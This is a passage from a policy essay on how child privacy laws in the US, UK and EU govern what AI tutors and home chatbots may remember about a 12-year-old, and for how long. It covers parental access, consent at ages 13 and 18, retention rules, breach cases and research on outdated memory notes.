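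The most relevant law for school products is California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014, which many other states have copied. It forbids the operator of an educational service from building a profile of a pupil except for school purposes. A mastery record clearly serves a school purpose. The vendor could argue that a guess about a disorder does too, and the Act does not require the vendor to ask a parent first. General-audience services are exempt, so the Act does not limit what Maya's home chatbot remembers, even if she uses it only for homework.

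## What say the child has, and what changes at 13 and 18

Adults and companies make almost every decision about what Maya's two products remember. Under COPPA her father's consent is enough, and her own refusal has no legal effect. FERPA gives her no rights over her records while she is a minor at school. European law gives her more say because it treats children as already having rights, which they gradually become able to use alone.

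### Authority that grows with understanding

The idea that children should have more say as they mature comes largely from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' guidance of their children if it fits the children's "evolving capacities". Under Article 12, a child who can form a view may express it on any matter that affects them, and adults must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy and correspondence. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so it does not bind American schools or companies.

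In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention applied these articles to digital services in its General Comment 25. The committee said that companies relying on consent should get it from the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. It said that parents who monitor a child online should do so proportionately and take account of the child's growing capacity. It warned that careless monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. It did not set an age at which a child understands enough.

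English law's test for whether a child can make their own decision comes from a 1985 ruling. Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, had challenged official guidance that let doctors advise girls under 16 about contraception without telling their parents. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up their own mind on the matter. A child can therefore be competent to make one decision but not another.

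At 12, Maya can fully understand the note about fractions. She can understand the panic note too, but she may not realize that a remark she typed one evening could still affect her lessons at 15. To judge the dyscalculia note, she would need to know what the disorder is, how little a run of homework mistakes proves and who might see the entry, and many adults would struggle with that.

A doctor can find out what a girl understands by talking to her, but a company with millions of young users can't easily do the same, and few parents would want a chatbot to assess their daughter's maturity and store the result. Fixed ages are crude but much easier to apply. Scotland combines the two approaches under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. A child there can exercise data rights if they have a general understanding of what that means, and the law presumes that children of 12 or over have that understanding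 unless someone shows otherwise.

### Whose rights they are

Under the GDPR, the rights to see, correct or erase personal data belong to the person the data is about, so they are Maya's even when her father exercises them for her. The ICO advises organisations to deal directly with a competent child. A parent may still act for such a child if the child authorises it or it is evidently in the child's best interests.

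If Maya lived in Edinburgh, she could therefore ask the chatbot's maker for her memory file without going through her father. But if the company relied on consent, she could not give it herself, because the UK's minimum age for consenting to online services is 13. For a year, she could ask the company to erase the notes but could not consent to them. This gap is defensible because a mistaken refusal usually harms a child less than a mistaken permission.

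The GDPR also accounts for children who need help that a parent might block. Under Recital 38, part of the regulation's explanatory text, a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A girl who wants to ask a helpline about violence at home cannot safely ask the violent parent for permission, and a child who is embarrassed to ask a parent may give up on getting help. General Comment 25 recommends the same exemption, and the UK's Data Protection Act includes it.

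Maya's home chatbot would not count as counselling merely because she confides in it. If every product in which children mention their worries counted, hardly any company would need a parent's consent. A charity's chatbot for anxious teenagers has a much better claim, but the exemption removes only the need for a parent's consent. The charity must still justify keeping what Maya types. COPPA has no equivalent exemption, although most charities fall outside it.

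### When Maya turns 13

From Maya's thirteenth birthday, COPPA lets an American chatbot company collect new information from her without asking her father. The COPPA Rule doesn't make his earlier consent expire or require the company to ask Maya in his place. COPPA's limits apply to information collected from a child, so there is a good argument that they still cover the notes from when she was 12. They don't cover what the chatbot adds after she turns 13. Her memory file could then contain entries with different legal protection, and the company may not have recorded which are which.

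Turning 13 changes much less for Maya at school. The vendor no longer needs the school's authorization under COPPA, but FERPA still limits what the vendor may do with her records, and her father keeps his rights over them. Federal law would then protect her tutor's notes more than her chatbot's, even if she told the chatbot far more about herself.

European and British regulators disagree about what happens to a parent's consent when the child becomes old enough to consent for herself. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, she can then confirm, change or withdraw it, but it remains valid if she does nothing. The company must tell her that she can withdraw it. Under the ICO's guidance, a parent's consent always expires at that age, so companies need to refresh it. A French company could therefore rely on Maya's silence at 15, while a British one would have to ask her at 13. Neither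 rule would help her if the company relied on legitimate interests, because there would be no consent to renew.

### When she turns 18

FERPA transfers a parent's rights to the student at 18, or when the student enters college, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Maya then gives any consent the law requires before a school releases her records, and she can inspect the records her old schools still hold. Her father generally needs her permission to see them, although a school may share records with the parents of a student who is their dependant for tax purposes. The school's decision to use the tutor remains in effect because it never depended on her father's consent.

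In Europe the child already holds the data rights, so the main change at 18 is that her father can no longer exercise them for her. In Britain she also loses the high-privacy defaults of the Children's Code. Under New York's Child Data Protection Act, once a company learns that a protected user has become an adult, it must tell her that she may lose some protections and get her informed consent before it continues processing the data that the Act protected.

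| Law | Age that matters | What happens to the earlier permission |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | 13 | It does not formally expire, and the company need not ask the child |
| FERPA | 18, or entry to college | The student takes over the parent's rights, but the school's choice of vendor stands |
| GDPR, in the EDPB's view | 13 to 16, depending on the country | It carries over, and the company must tell the child that she can withdraw it |
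| UK GDPR, in the ICO's view | 13 | It expires, and the company must ask the child |
| New York Child Data Protection Act | 18 | The company needs the new adult's own consent |

All of this assumes that the chatbot's maker has Maya's real date of birth. If she claimed to be 13 when she was 12, the company will treat her as an adult when she is 17.

None of these laws distinguishes between kinds of note when a child turns 13, though doing so would make the choice easier. If everything lapsed, the tutor would lose its record of Maya's progress overnight, and most children would click "yes" to get it back. If everything carried over, she would inherit a file she never agreed to and may not know exists. The record of skills can reasonably carry over with a notice. The company should ask her about the panic note and stop using it until she answers. The dyscalculia note should lapse unless a qualified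 person has confirmed it, and a pop-up would be a poor way for a 13-year-old to learn that software has flagged her for a possible disorder.

The case for ending every parental power at once, including linked accounts and access to transcripts, is stronger at 18, because a parent has no more claim to an adult child's chats than to their letters.

### A secret from her father

Suppose Maya, still 12, tells both products that she panics in timed tests and that her father must not find out. He wants her to sit the entrance exam for a selective school, and she expects he would give her more practice papers if he knew. He notices that she is unhappy and asks to see what the products have stored.

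In the United States, he would probably get the note from the tutor. FERPA gives parents access to education records and has no exception for a pupil who objects. COPPA would let him review what the chatbot collected from her if its maker knows she is under 13. A year later, he would have no clear federal right to see what she had told the chatbot since turning 13, but the school would still have to show him the tutor's notes.

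In England, if Maya understands what she is asking for, the chatbot's maker should normally refuse her father's request unless she agrees or disclosure is clearly in her best interests. In Scotland, the company would start by presuming that she understands. Parents of pupils at many English state schools have a separate right to see their child's educational record, which might include the tutor's notes.

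### The case for parental authority

Maya's father can help only with what he knows about. He may be able to drop the entrance exam, speak to her teacher or recognise the panic as part of something that began last year. Maya may also be wrong about how he would react. He is legally responsible for her welfare, whereas the companies have commercial reasons to keep her confiding in their products.

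American constitutional law supports him, at least against a public school. *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) concerns California policies under which schools told parents about a child's gender transition at school only if the child consented. One couple learned of their daughter's transition from a doctor after she had attempted suicide. A trial court blocked the policies, an appeals court suspended that ruling, and on 2 March the U.S. Supreme Court put the ruling back into effect for parents who object.

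In an unsigned opinion, the Court called parents "the primary protectors of children's best interests". It concluded that the parents would probably win on their claim that the Constitution protects their right to take part in decisions about their children's mental health. It suggested that California could still protect children by withholding the information from parents who would abuse them.

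Maya's panic in tests is a smaller matter, and no school has made a decision about her mental health without telling her father. But a public school would now have difficulty defending a policy that let pupils hide such notes from a parent who asked to see them. FERPA often gives parents the same access without a constitutional claim. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 2026 California's education department told schools that parents may see support plans that record a pupil's gender identity.

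The ruling gives Maya's father no claim against the maker of her home chatbot, because the Constitution limits governments, not private companies. It also doesn't clearly require a school to volunteer every worrying note to parents. LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student’s gender identity* (2026) reports that a California district may disclose a student's gender identity to parents who ask, but that the judge kept in place an order against its policy of requiring staff to notify parents.

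*Mirabelli* is also provisional. The National Center for Youth Law, which supports pupils' confidentiality, notes that the Court restored the trial court's order only in part and only during the appeal. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, called the assessment preliminary. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had decided difficult questions without full briefing or argument, though she accepted that California might have gone too far. The case was still before the appeals court in September, when dozens of organisations urged that court to side with the parents, according to Catholic World Report's *Coalition backs parental rights lawsuit over California transgender student policy* (2026).

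Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, asks who would decide which parents are abusive, and whether a child's own fear would be enough. A chatbot company deciding whether to show Maya's file to her father would face the same problem, with much less information than a school has.

### The case for confidentiality

The American Constitution Society (2026) argues that the Supreme Court disregarded ample evidence that forced disclosure harms children. Disclosure can also harm children in families without abuse. If Maya learns that her father can read what she types, she may stop typing it. He would then learn nothing new, and she would lose a place to ask for help. England's High Court took this risk seriously in 2006, when it refused to require doctors to tell parents that a girl under 16 had sought advice on contraception or abortion.

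But a chatbot is a poor substitute for a doctor. A doctor who keeps a girl's confidence has assessed her, which the chatbot's maker has not, and can encourage her to talk to her parents. The doctor also answers to a professional regulator. Hiding the note from Maya's father would not make it private either, because the company would still have it and might use it. For an ordinary worry, it would be better for the chatbot to answer her, save nothing to the memory file and delete the logs soon afterwards. That would leave no lasting record for her father to demand or the company to use.

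A threat to Maya's safety is different. If she wrote that she was hurting herself, an adult, usually a parent, should know quickly. If she wrote that her father was hurting her, alerting him could put her in more danger, so the company would need another adult or a support service to contact.

The child should know beforehand what parents can see. Under the Children's Code, a service that lets parents monitor a child must give the child an obvious sign when monitoring is on. Maya could then decide what to type with some idea of who might read it.

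### What parents and teenagers want

Many parents want something short of constant surveillance. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. They showed the parents invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, such as one where the child wanted to get around a school firewall. Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted to read full transcripts afterwards, and eight wanted summaries. Some wanted more than one. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often.

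Only a few parents explicitly raised the child's privacy, and some said that safety should override it. The researchers chose exchanges that were likely to worry some parents, which may have made parents want more oversight. The sample is also too small to show how common each preference is.

For the main study in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight American parents and 13 specialists with a background in developmental psychology. The participants read extracts from real conversations between young people and characters on Character.ai, a companion chatbot site. Parents tended to see high risk in a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation, while the specialists looked for repetition over time. Parents wanted to hear about a range of sensitive subjects, but the specialists preferred to involve them only in a crisis.

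Under the specialists' approach, Maya's father would not hear about a single remark on timed tests. But the chatbot can detect a pattern only if it keeps some record of earlier remarks, so limiting what parents hear might require it to remember more.

Alerts also depend on software recognising danger. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about a third of risky interactions between young people and AI. Alerts would therefore protect a child less than the setting appears to promise if a parent relied on them instead of reading transcripts.

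Teenagers' own views are harder to find. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask children, and Yu and colleagues received donated chats from 11 young people but interviewed only adults. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents believed that no digital possession should be exempt from monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. They also cite a study of children's reviews of parental control apps, in which 76% of the reviews gave one star. Annoyed users may be more likely to write reviews, so that figure doesn't represent children in general. Neither study was about AI memory.

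Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most proposed protections remained untested. They also cite an earlier review showing that adults often define what counts as safe. This research leaves open whether a 14-year-old would rather have her father read a summary, receive an alert or see nothing.

Driscoll and colleagues suggest a compromise: the child's chats are private by default, and a parent who wants to see more must give a purpose and a time limit. A worrying message would prompt a short conversation between parent and child, and any extra access would end once they had resolved the concern. The compromise fits the idea of evolving capacities well, but nobody has yet shown that families would use it.

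### The dispute over the CHATBOT Act

The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill that two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in the U.S. Senate on 28 April, would give parents much more power. It would require a parent's verifiable consent before a teenager under 18 could open a chatbot account, five years beyond COPPA's limit. Children under 13 would need a "family account" controlled by a parent, which would be optional for families of teenagers. If a parent withdrew consent, the company would have to disable the teenager's account.

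The bill would cover Maya's home chatbot but not her tutor, because it excludes products limited to education. It does not require companies to check ages, but it treats a company as knowing a user's age if the circumstances fairly imply it. A stored note such as "user is 12" would therefore be much stronger evidence of that knowledge than it is under COPPA.

The most important provision for memory lets a parent with a family account set how long, or for how many messages, a chatbot may use a child's data before deleting it from memory. The account must start at the most protective setting and offer several preset levels that balance protection against usefulness. Maya's father would have more precise control than an on-off switch provides, but he could not keep the fractions note and reject the guess about dyscalculia.

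The same account would give him a full record of her conversations and tools to analyse them. A one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) presents monitoring "at scale" as one of the bill's features. The provision treats a child of 8 and a teenager of 17 the same, and has no exception for a teenager who seeks confidential help.

The sponsors say parents lack information and control. In *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, Senator Cruz says chatbots have left many parents "in the dark". Senator Schatz cites reports of chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves and isolating some from their families and friends. Senator Schiff also mentions emotional dependency and exploitation.

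Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the Senate's commerce committee unanimously approved the measure on 5 August as part of a package, and that the House passed a different package in June. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. The full Senate and the House would still have to pass it.

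The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for teenagers' access to AI. The sponsors can answer that teenagers don't need a family account and that parents who open one can choose its settings. But if a parent doesn't open one, the company must lock the listed settings, such as notifications and rewards, at their most protective level. A mother who wants to relax those settings for her 16-year-old son must open an account that also lets her read everything he writes, and he can't check whether she does.

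The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, is more sympathetic. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls the bill flawed but praises it for letting parents adjust a child's experience, because this suits different families better than bans. Ambrose advises against prohibiting targeted advertising, which the bill would do for minors, and against mandatory age checks for everyone. ITIF would prefer an optional signal that parents set on a child's device to identify the user to apps as under age. This would help a chatbot company apply the right default for Maya without collecting more data about her, but it wouldn't determine what her father may read.

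The bill also has a gap in its protection of teenagers without family accounts. It lists the settings that companies must lock for them, but the limit on memory appears separately. The list mentions "privacy" settings in general, so a regulator might read it to include memory. If not, a 15-year-old whose parents consented but never opened a family account would have her notifications turned off, but the chatbot could still remember everything she told it.

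## How long a memory may be kept

When Maya's father lets a product remember her, his consent, the stored data and the effect on the product's answers can each last for a different length of time. His consent lasts until he withdraws it or the law stops recognising it. The data lasts until the company deletes it. A note about Maya affects the product's answers for as long as the product uses the note or anything it built from the note.

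Suppose the tutor saves "may have dyscalculia" in January, gives Maya only easy ratio problems until June, and then deletes the note. The tutor's estimate of her skill still rests on five months of easy problems, so it may keep choosing easy ones in September. Conversely, a company that switches memory off but keeps the old chats still has the data, even though it no longer affects any answers.

COPPA sets no expiry date for a parent's consent, although a company must ask again if it materially changes what it does with the data. In Europe, people can withdraw consent at any time, and regulators recommend that companies renew it at suitable intervals but don't say how long those intervals should be. Most of the law on duration concerns how long a company may keep the data.

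### COPPA's retention rule

Section 312.10 of the COPPA Rule, set out in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, covers personal information that a company collects online from a child under 13. The company may keep the information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and must then delete it securely. It may not keep the information indefinitely. It must also have a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it, and must include the policy in the privacy notice on its service. The "reasonably necessary" limit dates from 2013. The 2025 amendments added the ban on indefinite retention and the written policy, which companies needed to have in place by 22 April 2026.

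The rule sets no maximum period, and companies may keep data for several purposes. An early draft barred them from keeping data for a "secondary purpose", and an advertising trade group asked whether personalising content would count as one. The Federal Trade Commission dropped the phrase and said personalisation is allowed if the notice discloses it along with the business need and the timeframe. The maker of Maya's home chatbot could therefore give "personalising answers" as its reason for keeping all three notes. The agency also declined a proposal from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, to limit retention to what was necessary and proportionate for the service a child or parent had requested.

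Newby, Razmazma and colleagues write in *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, that "for as long as necessary" is not an acceptable timeframe. A policy must give specific periods, but it can probably describe the data in broad categories such as "education information". The fractions note and the dyscalculia guess could then share one deletion date, although the reasons for keeping them are very different.

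The FTC's example of an acceptable period runs from the child's last use of the service. This works for an abandoned account, but the period never starts for a child who keeps using the product. If the chatbot deletes notes 18 months after the last use, and Maya uses it every week until she turns 18, a worry she typed at 12 could stay in the file until she is 19 and a half. The company would still have to show that it needed the note for all that time, but a parent who read "18 months" in the notice probably wouldn't expect it to be kept that long.

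Section 312.10 also inherits COPPA's uncertainty about inferences, so it may not limit how long the company keeps the dyscalculia guess.

### The dispute over a flat ban

Ferguson voted for the amendments but called the ban on indefinite retention "poorly conceived" (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Under the older wording, a company could keep a child's data permanently if the data still served the purpose it was collected for. Ferguson warned that under a flat ban, adults might be surprised to find their childhood diary entries, photographs and emails erased. He also objected that the amendments don't define "indefinitely". He argued that the ban is meaningless if a company can comply by promising to delete data within two hundred years, and that otherwise he could not see how it differed from the existing necessity test.

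In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, which Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter joined, Bedoya (2025) defended the ban on indefinite retention by citing the agency's recent cases. Companies had started to claim that keeping children's data forever was "reasonably necessary". Microsoft, for example, had allegedly kept data from children who never finished creating an Xbox account. Bedoya thought the clarification was especially important while AI developers were competing for training data, and he repeated that wanting to improve algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely.

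Ferguson is right that the ban adds little to the necessity test, which a two-hundred-year period would fail anyway. A company must now also choose a period in advance and publish it, which is more useful because parents and regulators can challenge the period without first having to find out how long the company keeps data.

His point about diaries is harder to answer. Some commenters asked the FTC to confirm that companies could keep data when a child or parent told them to, and the agency made no exception for this. But a child writes her own diary, while software writes a memory file about her, usually without being asked, if Dash and colleagues' study of adults is any guide. At 25, Maya might be glad to find her old stories, but she is unlikely to miss a note that she was "weak on ratios".

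Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days after the vote. Privacy Daily's *Holyoak Sees Potential Changes for FTC's COPPA Rule* (2025) reported in March that another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, also had concerns about the wording on indefinite retention. The agency still published the amendments in April with the ban intact. Ferguson has since told senators that enforcing COPPA is one of the agency's main priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update*.

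### The Alexa recordings

The nearest precedent for AI memory is the US government's 2023 case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. When a child spoke to an Alexa device, Amazon saved an audio recording and a written transcript and connected both to the child's profile. More than 800,000 children had profiles, according to the FTC. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings forever unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even after such a request it kept transcripts in some databases.

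According to the FTC, Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to voice commands, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The first purpose ends quickly, since a recording of a child asking for a song is no longer needed for that purpose once the song plays. Improving a product never ends, so a company that relies on it can always claim to need the data for longer. "Personalising answers" has the same weakness as a reason for keeping Maya's notes.

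Amazon settled the case and paid a $25 million penalty. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order requires Amazon to delete a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep it. That exception addresses Ferguson's diary problem by letting parents decide.

The Alexa order is weak authority on how long is too long, because the parties agreed to it and no court ruled on the question. It also concerned recordings of what children said, not conclusions about them. The FTC also reached a settlement with Kurbo, a weight-management app for children and teenagers. Newby and colleagues report that the agency objected to Kurbo keeping children's data for three years without a purpose, whether or not the account was active. A company that deleted Maya's notes 18 months after she stopped using its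 chatbot could cite the Alexa order, but one that waited three years would need a good reason.

### Europe's principle and FERPA's silence

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purposes require. Like COPPA, it sets no number of years. The organisation must tell people how long it will keep their data or what criteria it uses to decide, so a school could say "until the pupil leaves" without giving a date. Organisations may keep data longer for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. The principle applies to both Maya's own words and the dyscalculia guess.

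The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date, so a note may have to be corrected or deleted well before its scheduled deletion date. If Maya masters ratios in April and the tutor has evidence of it, keeping "weak on ratios" in her file until August could breach this rule, even if August was a reasonable deletion date. Section 312.10 has no equivalent requirement.

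FERPA sets no general deletion date. A school may keep an education record for decades, and may destroy it at any time unless a parent has an outstanding request to see it. FERPA requires some recipients to destroy records, such as researchers who have finished a study for a school. But it has no such rule for vendors that receive records under the school official exception, so the contract normally determines when the tutor's vendor must delete Maya's file.

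State laws fill part of this gap. California's student privacy law, for example, requires a vendor to delete a pupil's data when the school asks. But the school must still act first, and the 180 days allowed by the AFT–Microsoft standard also begin only when a school starts a deletion.

Other laws require schools to keep records. De Mooy, Jerome and Kasschau (2017) point out that many American laws and regulations require organisations to hold certain data for a set period but do not explicitly require them to dispose of old information. California's regulations divide pupil records into three classes. Schools must keep the most basic records, including subjects taken and marks, permanently. They keep a second class, which includes special education assessments, until the pupil leaves or the records stop being useful. They may keep other records, such as teachers' ratings, only while these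 are useful. In England, many schools follow records managers' guidance and keep a pupil's main file until the pupil's 25th birthday.

A school that must keep Maya's final maths mark does not have to keep the daily estimates behind it. But a cautious administrator might export the whole memory file into her school record, and a remark about panic that should have expired within a term could then stay there for years. If staff copied the dyscalculia guess into a special education file, federal law would require the school to tell her father when it no longer needed the information to educate her, and to destroy it if he asked. The school could still keep basic facts such as her grades permanently.

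### What old records cost at Illuminate

The Illuminate Education breach shows what can happen when a vendor keeps pupils' data too long. The company sells software that schools use to track attendance and grades (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action*, 2025). According to an FTC complaint, a hacker got into its databases in late December 2021 with the credentials of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The databases held the personal data of 10.1 million students, including dates of birth, student records and health-related information. Illuminate had known about security weaknesses since January 2020 and stored student data in plain text until at least January 2022. It took nearly two years to tell some districts about the breach, and those districts together had more than 380,000 students.

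Bad security caused the breach at Illuminate Education, but keeping old data gave the hacker more to take. *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $5.1 Million from Illuminate Education* (2025), an announcement from New York's attorney general, states that the company had failed to delete student data when its contracts with certain districts ended. According to the announcement, the stolen files covered about 1.7 million current and former New York students from some 750 schools. The figure combines both groups, so it doesn't show how much prompt deletion would have helped.

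Suppose a district enrols 1,000 new pupils a year and each stays for six years. At any time the vendor needs records on 6,000 children. If it also keeps each record for six years after the child leaves, a hacker can take 12,000 records, half of them belonging to people who no longer benefit from the product. If it keeps each record for only one year after the child leaves, a hacker can take 7,000.

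The penalties were small relative to the number of students affected. Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to three states. California received $3.25 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, and New York's $1.7 million came to about a dollar per affected student in the state. Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) notes that these were the first enforcement actions under the California and Connecticut student privacy laws. California had passed its law eleven years earlier, in 2014.

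The federal order may do more to change what vendors keep. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, finalised in June 2026, gave Illuminate 90 days to delete data that it did not need for its contracts and that its customers had not asked it to keep. Illuminate must also publish a retention schedule that covers former customers and includes a purpose, a business need and a set timeframe for deletion. These terms closely resemble section 312.10, but they protect students of all ages. Ferguson, by then chairman, voted for them.

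Schools can still tell Illuminate to keep data, so the order works only if they check what the company keeps. California's settlement addresses this by requiring the company to remind districts to review the data it holds, Mondaq reports.

EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) argues that holding less data is the best way to reduce the harm from breaches. This is particularly true of memory files, because they can include guesses about a child's health, which she can't change after a breach as she could a password.

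### What a longer memory adds to teaching

The educational case for long memory is that one week's mistakes can mislead about what a pupil needs. A pupil who struggles with ratios in March may have missed a lesson. If she struggles with them every spring for three years, she may need a different kind of help, and a new teacher each September could easily overlook the pattern.

There is some evidence that software can use a long learning history. On a benchmark built from such histories, *RegulaTutor* improved both the retrieval of relevant past evidence and the diagnosis of learners, on average across the models tested. Better diagnosis does not necessarily lead to more learning.

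*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found the largest and most reliable gains in programmes that used a language model as an active tutor and ran for eight weeks or longer. The analysis compared lengths of use, not lengths of memory, so it does not show that tutors should remember pupils for longer. Longer studies may also differ in other ways, such as how well teachers planned the lessons. At most, the result suggests that a tutor's memory should be able to last for a course of eight weeks or more.

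The five-month Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues supports memory over about half a school year. Support for anything longer is much harder to find, because hardly any of the studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed tested whether learning lasted, and immediate success does not always lead to lasting learning. A vendor that wants to keep a child's record for several years therefore cannot rely on this research to show that doing so is necessary.

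### Notes that outlive their truth

A product could keep notes for years without much harm if it reliably detected when they stopped being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions that they have broken a leg. The researchers placed both remarks in long chat histories. For each scenario, they asked the model whether the old fact still held, asked it a question that wrongly assumed the fact did, and gave it an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that it could answer well only by taking the change into account.

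The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the newer remark but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept a false assumption in the user's question. If Maya told her chatbot that her new teacher doesn't give timed tests, it might still plan her revision around her panic over them. If her father asked it for exercises "since Maya has dyscalculia", it might accept that even after she had done well on a ratio test. Newer models have since appeared, but a company that relies on its model to retire old notes should show that the model can do it.

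Notes that are still accurate can also distort answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on new questions, each paired with a short memory file averaging ten notes. In half of the failure tests, the notes concerned a different area of life and were irrelevant to the question. They inappropriately affected the median model's answers in 53% of these cases, and in some of the worst, notes about education affected answers about health. In the other half, the question called for a neutral answer but the file contained the user's beliefs or characteristics. The median failure rate was 97%, usually because the model's answer leaned towards what the user already thought.

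These rates show that even a short file can distort an answer, but not how often ordinary chats go wrong, because the researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail. If Maya asked why she had got a ratio problem wrong, a chatbot with the dyscalculia note might blame a disorder when she had only misread the question, and she might believe it.

### Four ways to end a memory

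A fixed expiry date is the easiest design to check and fits section 312.10 well, but a note can stop being true before it expires. With a 12-month limit, "weak on ratios" could remain for 11 months after Maya had learned ratios. The period should run from the day the product wrote the note or last received evidence for it, because a period that runs from her last visit may never start if she keeps visiting.

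A reset at the end of each school year would be simple to explain to children and would give them a fresh start with a new teacher. But each September the tutor would have to reassess where each child should begin. The earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing required two correct answers per skill, so checking 20 skills would take at least 40 questions, or perhaps two lessons. That is tolerable once a year, and a school could shorten it by using recent test scores. Even with a yearly reset, a wrong note written in October would last until summer.

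Gradual decay reduces a note's influence as it ages. Ding and colleagues describe a tutor called TASA that lowers its estimates of mastered skills along a forgetting curve, so that it teaches to what the pupil probably still knows. In a simple version, an estimate P₀ falls after t weeks to

P = P₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for the estimate to fall by half. With a half-life of 20 weeks, a mastery estimate of 0.95 falls to about 0.67 over a ten-week summer. The tutor would then test Maya on fractions again, and two correct answers would bring the estimate back above 0.95.

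Decay suits skills, because people forget them, but it works badly for the other notes. A written remark is either in the prompt or not, so a product can't easily halve its weight, and a guess about a disorder doesn't become more tentative as it ages. After a year the same formula still leaves about 16% of the original estimate, and the company still holds the data, so the data needs a deletion date as well.

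Renewed consent would make the family decide again, for example every September. The main problem is that many parents don't reply. Ferguson cites a study in which 23% to 45% of parents didn't respond to repeated requests for consent to a survey at school. If the tutor deleted the records of pupils whose parents didn't reply, those pupils would lose its help. If it kept the records, the request would have little point. It makes more sense to ask again only about sensitive notes, and to delete those if nobody answers. A child's birthday can also be a reason to ask, but birthdays come too rarely to keep a file accurate.

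### A schedule for Maya's three notes

No single method suits all three notes. Suppose the school tutor wrote them on 1 February 2027, and that the school had authorised the record of skills while her father had agreed to the other two kinds of note. A reasonable schedule would be:

| Note | Purpose | Latest expiry | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has mastered fractions, weak on ratios" | Choosing exercises and a starting level for the next school year | 31 October 2027, with gradual decay until then | New answers replace it, Maya leaves the school, or the contract ends |
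| "Says she panics in timed tests" | Offering untimed practice | 29 March 2027, eight weeks after she said it | The test passes, she says things have changed, or she or her father objects |
| "May have dyscalculia" | Prompting a qualified person to look at her work | 15 February 2027, two weeks after the tutor wrote it | That person reviews it, whatever they conclude, or her father objects |

The fractions note lasts longest because it has a clear use and a teacher can easily check it. The October date gives the tutor time to use the old estimate in September and then replace it using fresh answers. The school can keep her final mark under its own records schedule without keeping the estimates. No research supports these exact dates, and a school might reasonably choose others, but it should be able to explain its choices in the same way.

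If untimed practice still helps Maya after March, the tutor doesn't need to keep her remark. It can store the setting "timer off" until the end of the school year. The setting preserves most of the benefit and reveals much less about her if someone steals the file or the tutor uses the setting in the wrong place.

The tutor should keep the dyscalculia note for the shortest time because it cannot confirm the disorder and should not base its teaching on a guess. Within two weeks, someone qualified should look at her work and decide whether to discuss an assessment with her father. If an assessment later confirms the disorder, the result belongs in the school's special education records, which have their own rules. If nobody reads the note in time, the tutor should still delete it, because it has not helped her.

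The home chatbot has no school staff to review such a guess, so there is no good reason to save it, even for two weeks. The chatbot could use the tutor's limits for the other two notes if they run from the date of each note and not from Maya's last visit.

Deleting a note should also end its influence. When the tutor deletes the dyscalculia guess, it should give Maya some ratio problems at the normal level for her class and recalculate her estimate from those answers.

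## The right to see what the system remembers

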